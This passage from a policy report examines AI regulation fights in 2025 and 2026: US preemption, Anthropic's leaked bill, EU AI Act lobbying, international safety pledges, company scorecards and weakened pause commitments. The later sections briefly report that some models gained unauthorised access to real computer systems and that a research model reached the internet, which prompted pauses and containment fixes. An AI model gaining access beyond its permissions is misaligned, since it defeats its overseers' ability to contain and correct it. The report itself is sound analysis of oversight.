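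- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its power over deceptive practices displaces state rules on what AI models may produce.

Most of this stalled. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found that Commerce had still not published its evaluation, which left the communications regulator waiting. It also found that the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late. The law firm Faegre Drinker described states as stuck waiting and preparing for possible legal challenges.

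On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the first win for the department's task force. Colorado's law deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the suit is consistent with xAI's record of opposing rules on data and content while accepting some on catastrophic risk.

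In March 2026 the White House also published a national policy framework for AI. It had no legal force, so overriding state law still required a bill. By June there were two competing efforts. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that its central bargain was to take some powers from states for three years in return for federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification, and it preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

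The White House was meanwhile negotiating a different trade with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She wanted laws on children's online safety, age verification and deepfakes, and the White House wanted preemption. Axios thought these talks made it unlikely that the current Congress would set AI policy through the House draft. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would not override every state law on AI or child safety. The protections the spokesperson listed did not include frontier safety, so developers might have escaped state safety laws in exchange for new duties on other subjects.

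By then many executives wanted a federal law for another reason. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the export controls on Anthropic's models, some executives told Politico they considered the administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The White House held another meeting on 29 September, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December.

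### One national standard or many state laws

The best argument for a single national standard is that, without one, legislators in one state can set the rule for the whole country, though voters elsewhere have no say. A developer sells the same model in every state and would struggle to build a separate one for Massachusetts. If Illinois requires one check a year and Massachusetts requires three, the developer will probably do three. Some conflicts would be worse. If one state requires a company to publish what another requires it to keep secret, the company cannot comply with both laws. Lehane also points out that federal experts can see classified information.

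The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws is a weaker argument so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, particularly the publication of safety frameworks. That agreement makes a federal law easier to write, but it also means developers face fewer contradictions than the phrase "50 conflicting approaches" suggests. The laws apply mainly to very large companies, which can afford the paperwork for several similar laws.

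The strongest argument against preemption is that states could lose their laws long before the federal replacement works, a concern the Institute for Security and Technology raised about OpenAI's blueprint. State legislators have also moved faster than Congress. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and less than a year after it became law, the Massachusetts Senate had moved on to a bill requiring independent evaluation three times a year. A three-year freeze imposed in September 2025 would have prevented both that bill and the Illinois law.

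Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

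Much of the case for a national standard would also support a federal law that sets a minimum states may exceed. Such a law would bring in federal expertise without removing any state protection. It would not stop one strict state from setting the rule for everyone, so people who think that is the main problem still have a reason to want a limit on state rules. Some members of Congress refuse to regulate AI unless the same law restrains the states, so supporters of a minimum may have to choose between a law that overrides some state rules and no federal law.

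### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic turned its June framework into legislative language and shared a confidential draft with a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The fullest free account is *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving its case. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours. The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

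In June, Anthropic had said that Congress might take over subjects close to those three if the federal law was at least as strict as the framework, but the draft was less strict.

| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing to be explored | Register with Commerce; the lab may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
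| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Who acts | An agency, possibly through the courts | Commerce, only through a federal court |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

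The draft usually took the less strict option where the framework had offered policymakers a choice. It also left out automated research, the danger that worries Amodei most. Because it would have displaced state laws on third-party evaluation, it would probably have overridden the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic had been supporting only six weeks earlier.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the newsletter Transformer, found Anthropic's version weaker mainly because it let evaluators certify themselves, without any standards or licensing, and made it much harder for the government to block a model. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, a danger Anthropic itself had called "evaluator shopping"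 in June. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts, so the company was losing allies. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as now on the defensive.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post at length, with hostile commentary. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to put Amodei's ideas on pacing into law. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He pointed out that the thresholds came from California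 law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino defended preemption itself by citing nuclear power and high-risk medical devices, where federal rules also displace state ones. Those examples weaken his case, because in both fields a federal agency must approve the product before anyone can use it. Under the leaked draft, states would have given up power to a federal department that had to win in court before it could block a product.

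Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard to its use, quickly in an emergency. He compared this with how officials handle urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take down a dangerous model and let the company challenge the decision afterwards. He added that the government might see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had chosen.

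The attack on Hugging Face did minimal damage, so under the draft Commerce could have stopped the model behind it only by persuading a judge that something far worse was imminent. The draft's effect on a case like the Fable suspension is less clear. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could have suspended a model, while Cimino says the government would have kept its export controls, which it used against Fable.

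In his December post, Amodei conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the language in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He took responsibility for both mistakes. He wrote that he had not read the draft himself, but that if Anthropic had been seriously pushing to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with legislators in Washington. He described the draft as a quick attempt to show congressional offices that the company meant what it had published, and as one small part of a much longer process.

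Amodei did not concede that the draft was too weak on blocking. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to stop releases may become lax about what it approves because nobody makes it explain itself, while one that must justify its decisions in court tends to be more rigorous. This is a fair argument against arbitrary power, but it is less persuasive against Mowshowitz's alternative, in which the agency would still have to defend its order before a judge once the model was offline.

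Amodei also insists that what Anthropic advocates in private is the same as what it says in public. The comparison with the June framework makes that hard to accept fully, and he cannot personally vouch for a text he says he had not read. Most likely, staff who wanted a draft that Congress might pass gave up the contested parts, and no senior person compared the result with the company's promises. That explanation is less sinister than some critics suggest, but the draft still shows which parts Anthropic was willing to give up first.

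Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. Amodei now says the company will support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they fit his five November principles, and that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard. He is unsure whether Anthropic will draft legislation again. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic's objections evidently carry weight in Congress, so its position on any final text will be better evidence of its stance on regulation than its draft or its apology.

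### The companies' positions compared

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Massachusetts proposal | Overriding state law in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously supported | Supported | Supported, timing unclear | Supported | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for no duplicate duties | Unknown | Later recommended it as a model | Opposed | Supported |
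| Google | Opposed | Unknown | Opposed through trade groups | Unknown | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Unknown | Opposed through trade groups | Unknown | Unknown | Supported |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Warned against conflicting state laws |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Supported through a trade group |
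| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest pattern is that companies accept a rule in principle, or in an earlier and milder form, while opposing the stricter bill under consideration. In 2024 OpenAI fought SB 1047, which at the time would have required a yearly outside audit. Two years later it recommended yearly audits to Massachusetts as the reasonable alternative. Its executives could say that models had become more dangerous in the meantime, which is the reason Lehane gave for supporting more state bills. But the timing would also be consistent with OpenAI wanting to avoid further regulation after each new law.

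Anthropic is the only company in the table that supported all five state measures, though it first helped soften SB 1047. In Washington, however, the text it wrote was weaker than a bill already before Congress. Google and Meta have no recorded support for any of the state bills, and both wanted Congress to override state law. Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator is therefore a real change from 2025, but Google has yet to endorse any of these bills.

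More than half of the cells in the table are unknown, and most of those are for Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Nvidia. These companies may have taken no position, or they may have expressed one privately or through associations. The labs look more contradictory than the platform companies partly because they have put more of their views in writing.

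## Where companies stood in European and international negotiations

In the United States, most of the bills the companies argued over either failed or cover a single state. The European Union has had a binding AI law since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied over its text for years.

### What the companies asked for in 2022 and 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's rules depended on how people used a system. A chatbot would face light duties, while a system for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and need an assessment before sale. The first draft left out general-purpose models, which can be used for both purposes. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the talks among member states, proposed duties for developers of these models too.

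Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to the developers, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation based largely on documents released under freedom-of-information rules. In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that developers would find some of the rules difficult or impossible to meet. It wanted the duties to fall on whichever company adapted a model to a risky use. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Microsoft co-signed an industry letter in 2022 arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI.

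In September 2022, OpenAI sent E.U. officials a seven-page paper, later published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new assessment.

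The companies had a reasonable point because the same model can suggest recipes and rank job applicants, and a high-risk label would impose the heaviest duties on both uses. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it. More than 50 institutions and experts raised a similar objection in an open letter in April 2023.

These requests seem hard to reconcile with the US licensing agency that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted in May 2023. That same month, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning. The positions are not strictly contradictory, because licences would have covered only the most capable models, whereas the European proposals could have covered one as weak as GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also appeared between the requests and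 the licensing proposal. Yet a Commission official told Perrigo that at their first meeting, in June 2022, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the draft had changed substantially since.

The companies also had plenty of access to EU policymakers. Schyns found that by mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 28 meetings on AI with Google, 14 with Microsoft and 10 with Meta, compared with 18 with the European consumer organisation BEUC. Most members did not have to report their meetings, so the real totals may be higher. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

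### What the law contained

In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* concluded prematurely that the campaign had worked, because legislators had put off the question of general-purpose models. In June the Parliament approved a text that created separate duties for these models, including risk assessments, though it did not treat them as high-risk and omitted the amendment OpenAI disliked. OpenAI said it supported the separate category.

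The Act as adopted in 2024 kept that approach. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold Anthropic later suggested for the United States. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

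Google and OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but not regulation, and the law includes the section on these models that Microsoft had opposed. Meta had pressed for exemptions for open-source systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Act partly grants them. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork but not from the rules on systemic risk. The institute found no public record of Anthropic's position on the Act, so it is unclear whether the company supported or opposed it.

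### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission released it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people. Anthropic's American list does not include manipulation. In most cases, independent evaluators must help test the model. Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but need not wait for approval. After a serious incident,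 it has between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

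The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the other two chapters harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any of the code's three chapters. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does generally expect outside testing, which the Act does not expressly require. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so its objection must have extended beyond copyright to the safety rules, or to making any further commitments to the Commission.

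### Since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's maximum fine would be about $15 billion.

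European officials can take a model off the market, a power OpenAI does not want CAISI to have. OpenAI still signed the code, as did Google, whose plan for the United States does not specify whether officials would have that power. Because the Act binds both companies whether or not they sign, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would accept in a country without such a law.

Companies have tried to loosen the European rules. In 2024 Meta was the only big AI developer to sign an open letter complaining of inconsistent regulation across the EU, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that in March 2025 lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

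That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act and to the EU's privacy and data laws. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that it was largely the product of lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The proposal's main change to the AI Act was to delay the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring. It left the duties on frontier models, which address catastrophic risk, largely unchanged.

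### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

No regulator enforces the promises companies make internationally. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it.

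The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, after a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Neither list includes Amazon, Nvidia or SpaceX.

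The developers who signed made several promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with the models' limits and known risks.
- They will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

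The shutdown promise is the most useful because it also covers unreleased models, but the declaration does not specify when a company must use the shutdown mechanism. The promise to follow national standards adds little where a law already exists and nothing where the authorities have no standards. The evaluation promise has exceptions that would let a company refuse an evaluator it considered inappropriate.

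CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks means of enforcement, and the text indeed contains no penalties, deadlines or common limits on risk. The versions published by France and the Netherlands list verification among the urgent priorities, but neither creates a body to carry it out. Canada's version does not include the word "verification".

### Why companies refused

Google's and Meta's reasons for staying out of the Paris Call are unclear, but another agreement helps narrow them down. Six weeks earlier, both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch where executives agreed the accord, but Microsoft and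 Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should oversee everything. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

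| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
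| Nvidia | Signed later | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Not signed |

Different beliefs about the danger cannot explain this pattern well. The accord covers biological and chemical threats and models that hack other systems, and its requirement for an outside auditor is firmer than the one in Paris. Google and Meta accepted all of these terms in September. Microsoft turned down the accord but accepted similar concerns in Paris.

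Meta's choices fit a belief that companies should set and oversee their own controls. It signed the two agreements that let them do so and refused the two that give public authorities a role. Zuckerberg takes the same view in his essay, with Meta's own board approving its safety criteria. Aversion to open-weight rules is a less likely reason for Meta's refusal in Paris. The developers there only acknowledged the danger of people stripping safeguards from models, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights. Hugging Face and Mistral, which both depend on open models, signed.

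Legal exposure better explains the split over the European code. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, where it had trade secrets and training data to protect. Legal exposure probably mattered less in Paris because signing there created no new legal duty, though a court or regulator might later cite a company's promises against it.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that early in 2025 Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its own participation. Google then signed and Meta did not, so Google's doubts look more like a bargaining tactic and Meta's more like a settled objection. Altman's threat to leave Europe also looks more like a bargaining tactic.

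Google's absence from the Paris Call is the hardest to explain. It has accepted European oversight and proposed a regulator under federal supervision, so it does not object to public authority as such. It may want American standards to come first, since its own plan calls for other governments to recognise them, or it may have wanted to avoid acting before the White House did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed even though they faced the same White House. The declaration was still open to new signatures when Canada published it, and Google has changed its mind about a European text before.

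## Whether the companies act on the risks they describe

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they set themselves. Three groups of researchers have since tried to check whether companies have kept promises like these. All three relied mostly on what the companies disclosed, so a company that did good work in private would have scored badly.

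### Promises to the White House

Seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Nvidia and others joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

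The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, Nvidia 50%, and Apple 13%. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic because of a single question, a difference that means little because the researchers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their answers.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. They may have had good security that they kept private to avoid helping thieves, but at least one company documented each of the measures. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

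The scoring was generous in places. Companies that made no audio or images automatically got credit for labelling them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A high score therefore shows that a company did something about most of its promises, but not necessarily that it kept them.

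### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul promises led twelve companies to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

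The comparison is with industries that have managed danger for decades, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven companies gave internal auditors no role. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

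Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments but did not check whether the companies followed them. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million if it violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but it may also encourage them to make commitments that are easy to meet.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers conduct more broadly. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, across 37 indicators that included safety tests, whistleblowing policies and lawsuits over harm. They also sent a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

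Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert covered the subjects they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
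| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and fell 0.02 points short of keeping it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after doing more testing and publishing a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. The index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia.

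Even the leaders had serious gaps in their safety testing. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time, which is late if the danger is a model that misbehaves inside the company.

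The institute's choice of reviewers and indicators partly reflects its own campaign for strict AI rules. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two prominent critics of the race to build more powerful AI, and Sneha Revanur, who heads Encode, Anthropic's ally on the Massachusetts proposal. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks, so the index partly counts warning about risks as acting on them.

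Both of those indicators belong to the information-sharing domain. The American companies rank in the same order in each of the other five domains, apart from ties, so the ranking does not depend on rewarding companies for their opinions. The letter grades are more debatable because another panel might have set a different standard for a C.

The index also favours companies that publish a lot. The institute admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about safeguards, but a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has not.

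The index and the framework study support each other less than they seem to, because Stelling and colleagues did their research at SaferAI, a non-profit, and the institute used SaferAI's criteria to grade frameworks.

### How four companies weakened their promises to pause

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold.

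| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind (2023) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends to the industry (2026) |
| OpenAI | To pause near a danger threshold | May adjust its requirements according to what competitors do |
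| Google DeepMind | To pause near a danger threshold | Has in effect dropped the promise |
| Meta | To pause near a danger threshold | Has weakened the promise |

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It added in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", the existence of dangerous models elsewhere would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train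 or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. That same month the company turned on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it could not be certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But it also narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks in question. The company had also admitted to small lapses in 2024, including a round of tests that finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

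In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development either when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Both promises apply only once AI is very capable, roughly able to replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

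Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Amodei says the leading American companies are close together, so Anthropic may well be in such a race.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Federal politicians had shown little interest in safety. Some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

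Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise already had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the next version allowed it to do so whenever a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company that would have to pause on crossing a threshold also has a reason to deny crossing it. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not keep, and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports.

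They also pointed out that the change removed a credible signal of danger. A pause by Anthropic might have pushed governments and rivals to act, while a report in which the company admits to a high risk but goes ahead anyway would have much less effect. They added that if the problem was one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. About three months later, Anthropic published its proposal for a power to block releases, which at least makes its reasoning more consistent.

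Russell was harsher, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does not go that far. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has not promised to, and it has since delayed training its next models. But it has given up a commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

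The index's reviewers saw a common pattern in which companies need not apply their rules strictly if competitors don't, though the index does not give Google DeepMind's or Meta's reasons. If each company's standards depend on its competitors' standards, all the companies can lower them without breaking a promise. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a similar pressure on companies that refuse work on safety grounds.

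### When companies held back

The incident behind that report began early in 2026, when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, making this one of the most expensive refusals by any of these companies. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, so the military still got AI models.

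The refusal concerned only some military uses. The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

OpenAI provided most of the examples of restraint that summer. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source saying that the attack on Hugging Face had changed how the labs thought about building larger models safely. Fortune (2026) reported that both labs also paused some evaluations after their models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

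In August OpenAI adopted new safety practices. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), these included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The same month, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

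OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes the pause and the changes that followed. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Models must also pass a review before staff can use them and another before release. If OpenAI applies that rule properly, it will fix the late testing that the index's reviewers criticised in July.

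OpenAI's pause is strong evidence that a lab can stop on its own. The company left some of its most valuable work idle while it was preparing to sell shares and had no agreement with its rivals. However, the pause lasted less than two weeks and followed a containment failure that the company could identify and repair. It shows little about what OpenAI would do if a model were too capable for existing safeguards and the company knew of no fix.

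Restricted launches are more common than pauses. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers when it announced the model's broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits cost the companies sales and reduce misuse, but they do much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer can still use the full model.

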